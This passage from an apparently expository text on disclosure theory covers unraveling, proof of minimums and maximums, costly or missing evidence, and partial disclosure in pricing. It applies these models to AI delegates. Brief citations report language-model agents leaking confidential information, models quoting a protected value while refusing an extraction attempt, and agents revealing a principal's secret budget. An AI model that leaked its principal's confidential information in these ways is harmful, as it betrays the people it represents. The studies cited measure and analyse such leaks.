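- **Proof of a ceiling.** The consultant can prove that the need is at most its true amount. This creates no new equilibria, because a consultant seldom wants to avoid being grouped with those who need more. It does let a consultant who needs nothing say so credibly, which eliminates the equilibria with one and two messages. The one with three messages remains.

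The client has to treat a proven minimum as the exact amount the consultant needs. If proof of "at least €60,000" got a consultant €100,000, consultants who need between €85,000 and €100,000 would send it too, because €100,000 is closer to what they want than the amount they need is.

Much of the financial evidence available to a delegate proves only a minimum. Mathis mentions a seller who asks a buyer to post a bond equal to the budget the buyer reports, which stops the buyer from overstating it. A bank statement works similarly, because it proves that the principal has at least the balance shown but cannot rule out a second account. That is enough for a tenant who wants to look solvent, but a haggling buyer who wants to look poor would need to prove a maximum.

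The sceptical reading of a vague statement is sometimes the figure closest to the middle, rather than the lowest. Suppose another consultant favours big projects at the expense of small ones, and wants to exaggerate each need's distance from €75,000 by a fifth. This consultant wants €135,000 for a project that needs €125,000, but only €15,000 for one that needs €25,000. Such a consultant never gains by making a need look closer to €75,000 than it is, so the client can read a vague statement as the figure nearest €75,000 that the evidence allows. Mathis's conditions for full disclosure cover this case. Consultants with large projects then need proof of a minimum, and those with small projects need proof of a maximum.

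Full disclosure cuts the client's typical error from €18,900 in the three-message equilibrium to zero, and the original consultant's from €20,400 to €7,500. Both would therefore choose the game with evidence before learning the need, but the consultant may regret it afterwards. A consultant who needs €35,000 wants €42,500, and would rather say "medium" and get €45,000 than prove the need and get €35,000. The same is true for about 27% of possible needs, those just below one of the three payments.

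The consultant could get most of the benefit without any quotations by committing in advance to a delegate that always reports the exact need. An attestation could show the client which program is running. The client would also need to know that the program receives the true figure and that the consultant cannot replace the program after learning the need.

### When only one of two facts has proof

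Suppose the project's cost has two unrelated parts, materials and labour. The consultant can prove the cost of materials but can only make claims about labour. Proving the cost of materials does not make those claims more believable, because the consultant still wants €7,500 more than the total. The earlier condition now applies to labour alone, with the range of possible labour costs in place of 1. If labour could cost anything up to €150,000, the consultant can still send three different messages about it. If it could cost at most €30,000, which is four times the bias, the consultant's claims about it convey nothing.

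Proof of one fact can still change beliefs about another if the two are correlated. Suppose a tenant's delegate proves a large bank balance and adds that its principal loves the flat and would stay for years. The landlord wants a long-term tenant and every applicant wants the flat, so every delegate says the same and the landlord learns nothing from it. But if half of all applicants are wealthy, and 40% of the wealthy ones and 60% of the others would stay for more than three years, proof of the balance lowers the landlord's estimate of the chance of a long stay from 50% to 40%.

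The landlord might also learn something about the delegate's honesty from a proved claim. Suppose half of all delegates always tell the truth and the rest lie whenever it helps them. The delegate states a balance, and the bank then confirms it. If every delegate expected the check, the dishonest ones would have given true figures too, and the landlord should still put the chance of honesty at 50%. If the check was a surprise, and dishonest delegates inflate the balance half the time when they don't expect one, a confirmed figure raises that chance to two thirds and makes the delegate's other claims more believable. Unexpected requests for proof can therefore help the landlord judge claims that nobody can prove, while proof that a delegate volunteers helps much less.

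### Proof and talk about the same fact

Dasgupta (2023), in *Communication via Hard and Soft Information*, studies a sender who can either prove a single fact exactly or talk about it without proof. The sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, as with the van sellers, who all want the highest price. Dasgupta finds that the receiver always learns the fact, with or without talk, if and only if the sender's payoff meets a condition slightly weaker than strict quasiconvexity. Roughly, the payoff must have no peak in the middle. A price that rises steadily with quality meets this condition, so letting the van sellers also make unproven claims would not change the outcome.

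Talk can prevent unraveling only when the payoff is M-shaped, with two peaks and a dip between them. Suppose a delegate is looking for an investor for its principal, a firm whose product has been on sale for 0, 6 or 12 months, each equally likely. One fund likes products about two months old, and another likes them about ten months old. The firm gets €200,000 if investors' average estimate of the product's age is 2 or 10 months, and €100,000 if it is 0 or 12. If the estimate is between 3 and 9 months, the firm gets at most €20,000, and at exactly 6 it gets nothing.

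Suppose delegates can only prove the age or stay silent. If all of them stay silent, investors estimate 6 months and pay nothing, so firms at 0 and 12 months prove their age and collect €100,000. A smaller silent group does no better, because any group that contains all the 6-month firms has an average age between 3 and 9 months. Investors therefore learn every firm's age.

Now suppose delegates that prove nothing can still say "early" or "late". New firms say "early", 12-month firms say "late", and 6-month firms toss a coin. Two thirds of the firms that say "early" are then new and one third are 6 months old, so their average age is 2 months. Likewise, the average age of firms that say "late" is 10 months. Every firm gets €200,000 and none has a reason to prove anything. The sender gains here by disclosing less, which is consistent with Dasgupta's general result that equilibria with more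 disclosure are worse for the sender.

### Whether the sender gains from having evidence

The consultant gained on average from having evidence, but other senders may lose. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, consider senders who always want the receiver to take as high an action as possible. They point out that, on average over its types, such a sender may do better in every equilibrium with evidence than in any equilibrium with cheap talk, or the reverse.

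A supplier whose product is of either high or low quality illustrates both cases. A buyer places a large order if the chance of high quality is above 90%, a small one if it is between 40% and 90%, and none if it is lower. The supplier earns €12,000 from a large order and €10,000 from a small one. If half of all products are high quality, a supplier who can only talk always gets the small order and earns €10,000. When evidence is available, suppliers of high-quality products prove their quality to earn the extra €2,000. Buyers then order nothing from the rest, so suppliers' average earnings fall to €6,000. If only 30% of products are high quality, suppliers who can only talk get no orders, but when evidence is available, suppliers earn €3,600 on average.

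Evidence can also let a sender be vague in a way that talk cannot. In one of Titova and Zhang's examples, the type is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver takes a low, middle or high action depending on whether its estimate of the type is below 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, or above 2/3, and it is also willing to take the high action at exactly 2/3. These actions give the sender 0, 1 and 3 respectively. With talk alone, the receiver always takes the middle action, so the sender gets 1. If every type proves itself exactly, the sender gets 4/3 on average.

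The sender's best equilibrium with evidence gives an average payoff of about 2.08. Types above 0.44 and types between about 0.17 and 0.23 all prove only that they are in one of these two ranges. The average type in this group is exactly 2/3, so the receiver takes the high action. A sender of type 0.1 would like to make the same claim but can't prove it, because it would be false. If senders could only talk, type 0.1 could make the claim too, and the receiver would no longer take the high action.

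## A firm that may have nothing to show: when silence has an innocent explanation

The buyers of vans knew that every seller had a certificate. Now suppose that one seller in ten, regardless of the van's grade, has lost it and cannot prove the loss. Of 100 vans, 20 of each grade, ten then lack proof for an innocent reason, and those ten are worth €3,000 on average. The 18 owners who could prove grade 1 hide their certificates. A van without proof is therefore worth (10 × €3,000 + 18 × €1,000)/28, or about €1,714, on average. An owner who can prove grade 2 does better by proving it, so unraveling stops with only the grade 1 owners hiding among the sellers who lost their certificates.

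A buyer who assumed the worst and offered €1,000 would now be wrong, and would lose vans to buyers who offered more. The grade 1 owners who hide their certificates get €714 more than their vans are worth. This gain comes from the sellers who really lost their certificates, who on average get €1,286 less than their vans are worth.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the same uncertainty and found that managers disclose only part of what they know.

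### Where unraveling stops

Take a firm that is testing a drug. Its value is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100 million, and the trial results would prove the exact figure. With probability *q* the results have not arrived, and the firm cannot prove that it is still waiting. If *q* is 1/4, the usual steps lead to this:

| Firms with results that stay silent | Average value of all silent firms |
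|---|---|
| All of them | €50m |
| Those worth less than €50m | €35m |
| Those worth less than €35m | €33.4m |
| Those worth less than €33.3m | €33.3m |

In the last row, the price of a silent firm equals the value of the best firm that stays silent, so no more firms want to disclose their results. A third of the firms with results withhold them.

The general formula takes a few lines. Measure value from 0 to 1 and let *T* be the cut-off below which firms with results stay silent. Firms without results make up a share *q* of all firms and are worth 1/2 on average. Firms that hide their results make up (1 − *q*)*T* and are worth *T*/2 on average. A firm exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so *T* equals the average value of the silent:

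*T* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*T*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*T*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*T*² + 2*qT* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

*T* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

Even a small chance *q* that a firm has no results lets many other firms hide theirs. If one firm in a hundred lacks results, about 9% of the others hide theirs. The total share of silent firms is exactly √*q*, here 10%, so nine out of ten silent firms are hiding something. Investors know this and value a silent firm at about €9 million, which is still twice what the hiding firms are worth on average. Because of the square root, *q* has to fall to a quarter of its level to halve the share of silent firms.

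Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that there is only one equilibrium. If there were two with different prices for silence, no firm would do worse in the one with the higher price and some would do better, so the average price would be higher there. But the average price must be €50 million in both, because investors pay what firms are worth on average. Smith also notes that the equilibrium price of silence is the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could justify, so investors are as suspicious as they can be without being wrong. For example, if firms with results stayed silent below €20 million or below €50 million, silence would be worth €35 million in either case, which is more than the equilibrium price.

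Later events can expose a firm that was hiding something. Jung and Kwon note that when investors learn bad news from another source, a silent firm may publish its own figures to show that it is worth more than they now assume. Suppose a rival's failed trial cuts the price of silent firms to €20 million, and one of them promptly proves that it is worth €30 million. Investors can conclude that it already had the results while it was silent.

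### When proof costs something

Silence can also have an innocent explanation when everyone has evidence, because showing it may cost more than it brings in. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, studied this case. The cost may be an auditor's fee. In Verrecchia's model, as Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, it is the harm that follows when competitors or employees learn something useful. Traders in the model who see no disclosure cannot tell bad news from good news that was not good enough to justify the cost.

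Suppose all the drug firms have results, and proving a value costs *c*. A firm at the cut-off *T* nets *T* − *c* if it proves its value and gets *T*/2, the average value of silent firms, if it stays silent. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*, so silent firms sell for *c*. If proof costs €10 million, firms worth less than €20 million stay silent and sell for €10 million. A firm worth €15 million is then underpriced by €5 million, but proving its value would cost €10 million. If *c* reaches €50 million, half the range, no firm proves anything. As *c* falls to zero, so does the cut-off, which gives Grossman and Milgrom's result.

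Before learning their values, these firms would prefer that none of them could prove anything. The average price is €50 million with or without disclosure, but 80% of the firms spend €10 million each to disclose, an average loss of €8 million. Smith concludes that a firm in this position would like to commit to never disclosing. Jovanovic found that the market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that this depends on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

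Changing the stakes would distinguish the two explanations. If the firms could be worth up to €200 million and proof still cost €10 million, the share that stayed silent because of the cost would fall from 20% to 10%. The share that stayed silent because outsiders could not rule out missing results would remain a third, because *T* depends only on *q*. Smith suggests that costs better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, as when firms black out parts of contracts they have to publish. Missing evidence better explains silence about clinical trials, because outsiders do not know when the results arrive.

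### One equation for both explanations

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat lost certificates and auditors' fees as the same kind of obstacle. Each firm has a cost of disclosure *c*, which it knows and investors do not. It proves its value *x* if *x* − *c* is at least *P*, the price of silence. Investors therefore set

*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the average value of the firms that do not find proof worthwhile. The equation gives Verrecchia's result if *c* is the same for every firm, and Dye's if *c* is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest. The two obstacles can occur together. If a quarter of the drug firms have no results and the others can prove theirs for €10 million, a silent firm is valued at about €34.1 million, and firms with results stay silent if they are worth less than €44.1 million.

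Bertomeu and colleagues show that every firm may disclose even when disclosure is costly, although economists often say that a cost leads some to stay silent. If the lowest possible value is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium as long as no firm's cost exceeds its value. A flat fee of €10 million breaks this condition because it exceeds the value of a firm worth €5 million, but a certifier could meet it by charging 20% of each firm's value. If all firms were silent and valued at €50 million, those worth more than €62.5 million would pay for proof. The average value of the rest would fall to about €31 million, so those worth more than €39 million would then pay, and so on down to zero.

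Even a flat fee may not keep firms silent if very bad outcomes are common enough. With evenly spread values, the best silent firm is worth *T*/2 more than the average silent firm. That gap shrinks as the silent group shrinks, and unraveling stops once the gap is smaller than the fee. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more frequent. There the gap never falls below one unit, however low the cut-off, so a fee of less than one unit never stops the unraveling.

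The equation can also have several solutions. In another of their examples, proof costs 3, a third of the firms are typically worth about 2.7, and two thirds about 7.4. Investors can then value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. At 2.9, most of the better firms prove their value, so mainly low-value firms stay silent. At 5.8, most of the better firms stay silent too, which justifies the higher value. Smith shows that every firm does at least as well when fewer firms disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that firms will probably end up at 5.8, because a silent firm could ask investors to value it at 5.8, and exactly the firms that would gain from this would ask.

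Readers' mistakes can also sustain disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, assume that investors read each proven report with some random error. The weakest firm that discloses may then be mistaken for a better one, whereas if it stayed silent, investors would infer that it was one of the worst. If the cost of disclosure is small, this produces full disclosure. At higher costs there are generally two equilibria, and in one of them raising the cost further increases disclosure.

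Firms could in theory remove the innocent explanation for silence by publicly wasting money. Suppose a drug firm without results visibly burns €50 million, its expected value, and investors then pay €50 million for the firm. They pay nothing for a firm that neither proves its value nor burns the money. A firm with bad results gains nothing by burning €50 million to get €50 million back, so every firm with results publishes them. This is an equilibrium in *Random Disclosure Costs*, but it leaves firms without results with nothing, while ordinary silence would have brought them €33.3 million.

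Models with a strict cut-off fit company data poorly, because managers often publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their random-cost model on 19,060 firm-years of annual earnings forecasts, measuring everything in standard deviations of earnings. They estimated that managers issued forecasts in about 38% of cases where earnings later came in one standard deviation above analysts' expectations, and in about 30% of cases where earnings came in one below. The estimated average cost of disclosure was 1.77 standard deviations, with a spread of 4.04. If costs follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about a third of them were negative, meaning the manager gained from publishing any news, good or bad. Fear of lawsuits or a wish to look forthcoming could explain this.

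Silence was only slightly bad news for these firms, since investors' estimate of earnings after a silence was 0.11 standard deviations below the average. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data fit a range of costs.

### Evidence that someone else holds back

Silence may also come from someone between the sender and the receiver. Take the consultant who can prove what a project needs and always wants €7,500 more than that. Suppose the quotations must pass through the client's finance officer, who always wants to spend €7,500 less than the project needs. If no quotation arrives, the client cannot tell which of the two held it back.

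The client has to assume some figure for a project without a quotation, and no assumption ensures that the client sees every quotation. The consultant prefers the assumed figure to the truth, and so withholds the quotation, if the real need is up to €15,000 below that figure. The finance officer does so if the real need is up to €15,000 above it. If the client assumes a need of zero, as a skeptical client would with the consultant alone, the consultant sends every quotation but the officer withholds those for the smallest projects. If the client assumes the maximum, the officer passes on every quotation he receives but the consultant withholds those for the largest needs.

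Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, proves that for chains of any length, full disclosure is an equilibrium if everyone in the chain leans the same way, but not if two of them lean in opposite directions and the receiver cannot see who blocked the evidence.

Record-keeping changes what the receiver can infer from silence. Buhai considers a sealed file whose existence, current holder and review dates are all public, as in a company's internal audit. If the holder keeps the file at a review, outsiders learn that its contents are not the kind that holder would have passed on. Without the log, they cannot tell whether anyone has reviewed the file or who has it. Delegates often send messages through platforms and other software, so similar logs might help a counterpart work out where a missing proof got stuck. That is an inference from Buhai's model, which deals with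 people and institutions.

### What a delegate's silence may mean

Dye's argument assumes that a sender can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) likewise assumes that AI agents can conceal a capability or a source of information but cannot fake one they lack. A landlord's delegate that asks for proof of income may not know whether the tenant's delegate can access the bank account or run the software that produces the proof. A tenant with a low income then benefits from having a delegate that appears poorly equipped to provide it.

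If Dye's formula carried over to delegates, private information would come out only slowly as proof tools became common. With 4% of delegates unable to produce a proof, 20% would stay silent, and four out of five of those would be hiding something. This extrapolates from a model of company managers and assumes that delegates lack tools only by chance. If installing a tool were free and the other side could see that it was available, a delegate without one would look like a seller who had refused an inspection.

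A delegate may also be silent because of its instructions. *Trilemma* (2026) measured how often agents built on seven openly available language models disclosed personal information, such as the fact that someone was unprepared. Agents disclosed the information in 71% of cases with no confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one, with 140 cases at each level. A counterpart that knew about the strong instruction would expect silence almost regardless of the facts, but one that did not know could easily take the silence as a sign of bad news.

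### Refusing every such question

An instruction to keep quiet is a good excuse for silence only if the principal gave it for reasons unrelated to the secret. As with the vans, a seller with a rule of silence gets the average price only if buyers can verify that the rule is binding and was set before the inspection.

If buyers cannot check when a seller adopted its rule, sellers with an old rule are like Dye's firms without evidence, and owners of bad vans can claim to have such a rule too. For the drug firms, if a quarter had bound themselves in advance and nobody could tell which ones, silence would again be worth €33.3 million. A firm that could prove the date of its rule would get €50 million, so every such firm would prove it. The remaining silent firms would have no innocent explanation, and the rest of the information would come out.

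The principal must also have known nothing useful when it set the rule. Suppose half of all van owners have looked after their vans, which are worth €4,000 on average, and half have neglected theirs, which are worth €2,000 on average. Nobody has seen a certificate yet. If every owner adopted a rule of silence, all vans would sell for €3,000. Careful owners expect to get more than that by showing certificates, so they decline the rule, and buyers can infer that an owner who adopted it probably neglected the van. A rule imposed on all sellers by law or by a marketplace avoids this problem.

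A sender that can commit to a reporting rule sometimes does better by revealing some information than by staying completely silent. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model, "Bayesian persuasion", the sender chooses its rule before learning the facts, and the receiver knows the rule. In the flats example, the tenant's delegate signs if it thinks the flat is at least 60% likely to be warm. A landlord's delegate could commit to recommending every warm flat and four out of nine cold ones. If 40 of 100 flats are warm, it recommends about 67, of which 60% are warm, and the tenant's delegate signs for all of them.

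| Rule | Flats let if 40 of 100 are warm | Flats let if 70 of 100 are warm |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Show the bills of every warm flat | 40 | 70 |
| Best rule fixed in advance | 67 | 100 |

Committing to silence is therefore worthwhile for a sender when the receiver would already do what the sender wants. Van sellers get €3,000 on average under any reporting rule, so they gain from silence only if it saves them the cost of proof or protects them from risk.

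The landlord's promise is hard to keep, because the owner of a cold flat always wants a recommendation. An independent program could instead recommend every flat whose owner submits bills proving it is warm, and four out of nine of the others. Owners of warm flats would want to submit their bills and owners of cold flats could not fake theirs, so no landlord would have to commit to anything. *Mediated Disclosure* (2026) shows exactly which kinds of evidence allow a mediator to achieve everything the sender could have achieved by committing in advance.

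A sender can also avoid an awkward answer by not learning it. In Escudé's model the sender cannot hide what it discovers, but it still influences the decision by choosing what to investigate. For example, a landlord could order a crude test that every warm flat and four out of nine cold ones pass, and then show the result. Escudé finds that making the sender's claims easier to verify works like giving it more power to commit, as long as it can prove good news. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when evidence is expensive to gather, the receiver is worse off if it can watch the investigation, because the sender can then commit to finding out less. The same holds when the search for evidence may fail, as in Dye's model.

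Public authorities have long refused to answer certain questions as a matter of policy. Guidance from the Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner, *When to refuse to confirm or deny*, allows an authority to "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds certain information. The authority must give this answer every time someone asks for information of that type, whether it holds any or not. Suppose the police have a file on one person in a hundred. If they refuse to answer every question about whether someone has a file, a refusal leaves the chance that the person has one at 1%. If they refuse only when there is a file, a refusal confirms that it exists. If they also refuse in a tenth of the cases without a file, a refusal raises the chance to about 9%.

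Refusing to comment consistently is difficult because an honest "no" is often useful at the time. In March 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* that companies may not mislead investors by denying merger talks, but may stay silent about them. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in *No Comment* (1988), told its clients the next day that the decision showed the importance of a "no comment" response. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, wrote that people would probably take even "no comment" as confirmation. They would be right if companies denied talks whenever there were none. A company that wants to keep a future merger secret must therefore also refuse to comment on false rumours, even when a denial would calm its shareholders.

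Consistency may be easier for software. A delegate could run a program that refuses all questions of one type, with an attestation showing which program is running and since when. Applying the commitment models to delegates is an inference, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes something closely related, in which AI agents in secure enclaves could commit to forgetting information or to never learning it. A delegate that can prove it has no access to its principal's budget has an innocent reason for not stating that budget.

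A language model can also reveal a protected value in the wording of its refusal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value that the model had already seen. The models leaked the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those they quoted it while refusing the request.

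## A shopper and an applicant who gain from partial proof

The drug firms could hide their results because investors did not know which firms had any. A principal may also keep some of its information private when proof is free and everyone knows it has proof, if proving everything would gain it nothing. Each van seller collected whatever value it could prove, but a shopper who proves what a good is worth to them only shows the seller how much to charge.

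Ali, Lewis and Vasserman model this with one shopper and one seller. Suppose a delegate is buying a software licence worth between €0 and €1,200 to its principal, with every amount equally likely. Supplying the licence costs the seller nothing. The seller names a price, which the delegate can only accept or refuse.

If the delegate has no evidence, a shopper buys at price *p* with probability (1,200 − *p*)/1,200. The seller maximises average revenue, *p* times that probability, by charging €600. Half of all shoppers then buy, so the seller earns €300 per shopper. The buyers gain €300 each on average, or €150 averaged over all shoppers. The shoppers who don't buy value the licence at €300 on average, so another €150 is lost, again averaged over all shoppers.

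If the delegate proves that the licence is worth exactly €1,000 to the principal, the seller charges €1,000 and the principal gains nothing. The same is true of every other value, so no shopper can gain by leaving a pool and proving the exact figure.

### Ranges that halve

A delegate with rich evidence can do better by proving a range. Ali and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which each range is half as long as the one above it, and the seller charges the lowest value in the range:

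| Range the delegate proves | Share of shoppers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| €600 to €1,200 | 1/2 | €600 |
| €300 to €600 | 1/4 | €300 |
| €150 to €300 | 1/8 | €150 |
| and so on | | |

Every shopper now buys, at an average price of €400. The licence is worth €600 to them on average, so they gain an average of €200. As a fraction of the highest possible value, the shopper's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and the seller's from 1/4 to 1/3. Both gain because the seller now also sells to shoppers who value the licence at less than €600. Those who value it more still pay €600.

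The seller has no reason to charge more than the bottom of a range. If it charged €700 after seeing proof of "€600 to €1,200", it would lose one shopper in six and its average revenue would fall from €600 to €583. A shopper who values the licence at €500 would like to pay €150, but cannot prove a value between €150 and €300. If the delegate proved an unexpected range, such as "between €400 and €550", the seller would assume the highest value in that range and charge €550. Skeptical inference means assuming the highest value here because a shopper never wants to look keener than they are.

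This pool is stable because the shopper who values the licence least, at exactly €600, would pay the same €600 after proving that exact value. The owner of the best van in a pool, by contrast, wanted to leave because the van sold for less than it was worth.

The ranges cannot be any longer. A seller who knows that the value lies between *a* and *b* charges *a* only if *a* is at least half of *b*, and otherwise charges *b*/2 and turns some shoppers away. Suppose the bottom of each range is a fraction λ of its top. A share 1 − λ of shoppers are in the highest range and pay 1,200λ. The rest face the same problem with every figure multiplied by λ, so the average price *P* satisfies

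*P* = (1 − λ) × 1,200λ + λ × λ*P*

The solution is *P* = 1,200λ/(1 + λ). *P* is lowest at the smallest possible λ, which is 1/2, where *P* = €400. Ali and colleagues use this argument to show that no other set of ranges gives shoppers a larger average gain when all values are equally likely.

In practice the delegate needs to prove only the upper limit of its range. If it proves "at most €600" and nothing lower, the seller can infer that it could not prove "at most €300". Shoppers in the highest range can stay silent and pay €600. Shoppers without evidence also pay €600, and nobody gains by pretending to have none, so missing evidence does not upset this equilibrium, although it did with the vans.

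However, proof of a maximum may be hard to get, since a bank statement proves only a minimum. Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could let shoppers prove that their income, age or address falls within a range. A zero-knowledge proof could do this.

### All or nothing

With simple evidence, the delegate has to prove the exact value or say nothing, and Ali and colleagues show that no shopper can then do better than without any evidence. Shoppers who prove their exact value pay all of it and gain nothing, so everyone who values the licence above the price for silent shoppers stays silent. Suppose that price were €400. Out of 1,200 shoppers with values spread evenly from €0 to €1,200, 800 would buy, for a revenue of €320,000. The seller could instead charge €600, sell to 600 of them and earn €360,000, so the price for silent shoppers never falls below €600. Shoppers with lower values can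 still buy by proving them, but they gain nothing either.

Simple evidence can also make shoppers worse off. If the seller assumes that silent shoppers have a value of €1,200, it charges them €1,200, so shoppers may as well prove their exact values. The seller then collects the full €600 on average, and shoppers gain nothing. This is also an equilibrium with rich evidence. The unraveling depends entirely on how the seller interprets silence and vague statements.

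Simple evidence becomes useful when there is a second seller. Suppose two vendors each offer a licence, and the principal needs one of them. The principal is equally likely to prefer either vendor, and would pay between €0 and €400 extra for the preferred licence, with every amount in that range equally likely. In this version of an example from Ali and colleagues, both vendors charge €400 if the delegate can prove nothing.

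With simple evidence, a delegate whose principal would pay more than €200 extra for the favourite proves this to the less favoured vendor and says nothing to the favourite. The less favoured vendor learns that the principal strongly prefers its rival and cuts its price to zero. The favourite infers from the silence that the principal would pay at least €200 extra, and charges €200 for the same reason that the single seller priced at the bottom of each range. If the principal would pay less than €200 extra, the delegate proves the amount to both vendors, and the favourite can charge only that amount. Nobody pays more than €200, and the average price is €150.

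The delegate must be able to show different things to different vendors. If vendors shared what they learned, each shopper's favourite vendor would charge exactly what the shopper's preference for it is worth. The average price would then be €200, still only half the original price.

### Matching what a designer could arrange

The halving ranges are the best that shoppers can do on average if each statement has to cover an unbroken range. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang let the sender prove any true statement, including one with gaps, such as "either about €300 or about €1,200". Suppose that of every five shoppers who prove this statement, four value the licence at €300 and one values it at €1,200. The seller charges €300, because that earns €300 per shopper, while charging €1,200 would earn only €240. The shoppers who value the licence at €1,200 each save €900.

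They compare disclosure with *information design*, in which someone who knows the shopper's value fixes a rule in advance for what to tell the seller. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris showed in 2015 that, in a market with one seller, such a designer can produce any average payoffs in which the shopper does not lose, the seller earns at least what it would earn without information, and their payoffs add up to no more than the good is worth. In the licence example, the seller must get at least €300 and the two together can get at most €600, so shoppers could gain up to €300 on average, twice what they gain without evidence.

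Ali, Kleiner and Zhang prove that voluntary disclosure can come as close as anyone likes to all of these outcomes. Their theorem covers many other games as well, and has three assumptions:

- **Exact proof never helps the sender.** Whatever the receiver believes, as long as it has not ruled out the sender's true type, the sender does at least as well as if it had proved that type exactly.
- **Every statement has a worst-case type.** For a shopper, this is the highest value that the statement allows.
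- **Types and payoffs are continuous in a suitable sense.** No single type has positive probability, and the receiver's expected payoff changes smoothly with its beliefs. Where several actions are equally good for the receiver, a small change in its beliefs can steer it close to the one that the sender likes best or the one it likes least.

Under these assumptions, the disclosure game has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that a rule fixed in advance could produce.

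The first step of the proof divides the types into finitely many groups and has each type prove which group it belongs to. A type cannot prove that it belongs to another group. If it sends an unexpected message, the receiver assumes the worst-case type, so the sender does no better than it would by proving its exact type. The first assumption makes exact proof unattractive, so any such division is an equilibrium.

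The second step deals with the fact that only a designer can treat identical types differently. Suppose half of all shoppers value the licence at €400 and half at €1,200. Without information, the seller would charge €1,200. A designer could group all the €400 shoppers with two fifths of the €1,200 shoppers. The seller would charge that group €400, and shoppers would gain €160 on average. With voluntary disclosure, the other €1,200 shoppers would prove the same statement as the group, which would push the price back up to €1,200. If values vary continuously, this problem almost disappears, because a group can include shoppers at €1,199 and leave out those at €1,200. The same approximation works with a finite number of values if each is rare enough.

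The first assumption fails for the vans, but it holds whenever the receiver can use exact knowledge to take everything the sender would gain from a deal, even if no money changes hands. In one of Ali, Kleiner and Zhang's applications, one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it. Suppose a developer wants to build as many flats as possible on an empty site, and the town council dislikes a number more the further it is from the council's ideal. A council whose ideal is 80 flats is indifferent between 160 and none, so if its delegate proves the ideal, the developer proposes 160.

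Suppose ideals are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the developer's profit is proportional to the number of flats. Without evidence, the developer proposes 100 flats, and councils with an ideal below 50 refuse. Halving ranges help here too. The developer proposes 100 flats to a council that proves its ideal is between 50 and 100, and 50 flats to one that proves its ideal is between 25 and 50. The council that wanted 80 flats ends up with 100 instead of 160. Steven Matthews found in 1989 that cheap talk can sort such vetoing parties into at most two groups, whereas evidence allows many more.

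### The price of a known limit

The shopper gains nothing from the purchase after exact proof because the seller makes a final offer. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang also consider a version in which either the shopper or the seller is chosen at random to make that offer. The shopper's evidence has no effect when the shopper makes the offer, so exact proof still never helps.

When language models have only one chance to name a price, they behave much like the sellers in the theory. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of models bargain over a single good. In one version, each model's prompt revealed only whether a mutually profitable price existed. In another, it gave the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. The bargaining was limited to one offer and one reply. When sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the offer, they took 69% of the gain from trade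 in the first version and 97% in the second. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27% in the first version to 0.4% in the second.

Exact knowledge did less harm for most models when the two sides could exchange more messages. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers that knew both limits took 75% if they moved first and 33% if they moved second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close to an even split, but sellers run by xAI's Grok 4.7 still took 99% when they moved first. Exact knowledge can also help the two sides reach a deal. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, although it also made the splits much more lopsided. Because Erdogan and colleagues revealed both limits at once, these comparisons do not isolate what a buyer loses by proving its own limit.

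An agent may also reveal its principal's spending limit without proving or stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers. They gave it either a description of the consumer that mentioned no budget, or a budget with strict instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay, which the experimenters had set between $50 and $500.

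Each extra $100 that the consumer would pay raised the estimate by $100 on average when the delegate had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Removing details such as occupation and lifestyle from the conversations made little difference, because the delegate's questions and choices still fitted the kind of person it was shopping for. Alavi and Nozari therefore doubt that instructions to the delegate can stop the leak. They suggest changing how people delegate, for example by using an intermediary that hides the shopper's identity, though such changes would make the delegate serve its principal somewhat less well.

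The halving ranges work only if the seller knows only what the delegate has proved. Suppose the delegate proves a value between €600 and €1,200, but the seller infers from its questions that the value is between €900 and €1,100. The seller's best price is then €900 instead of €600. A principal who wants the protection of a range may have to tell the delegate less about themselves.

### An applicant who needs only a yes

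An applicant may hold back for a different reason. The applicant wants only approval, and a good applicant can get it with either exact proof or a vaguer statement.

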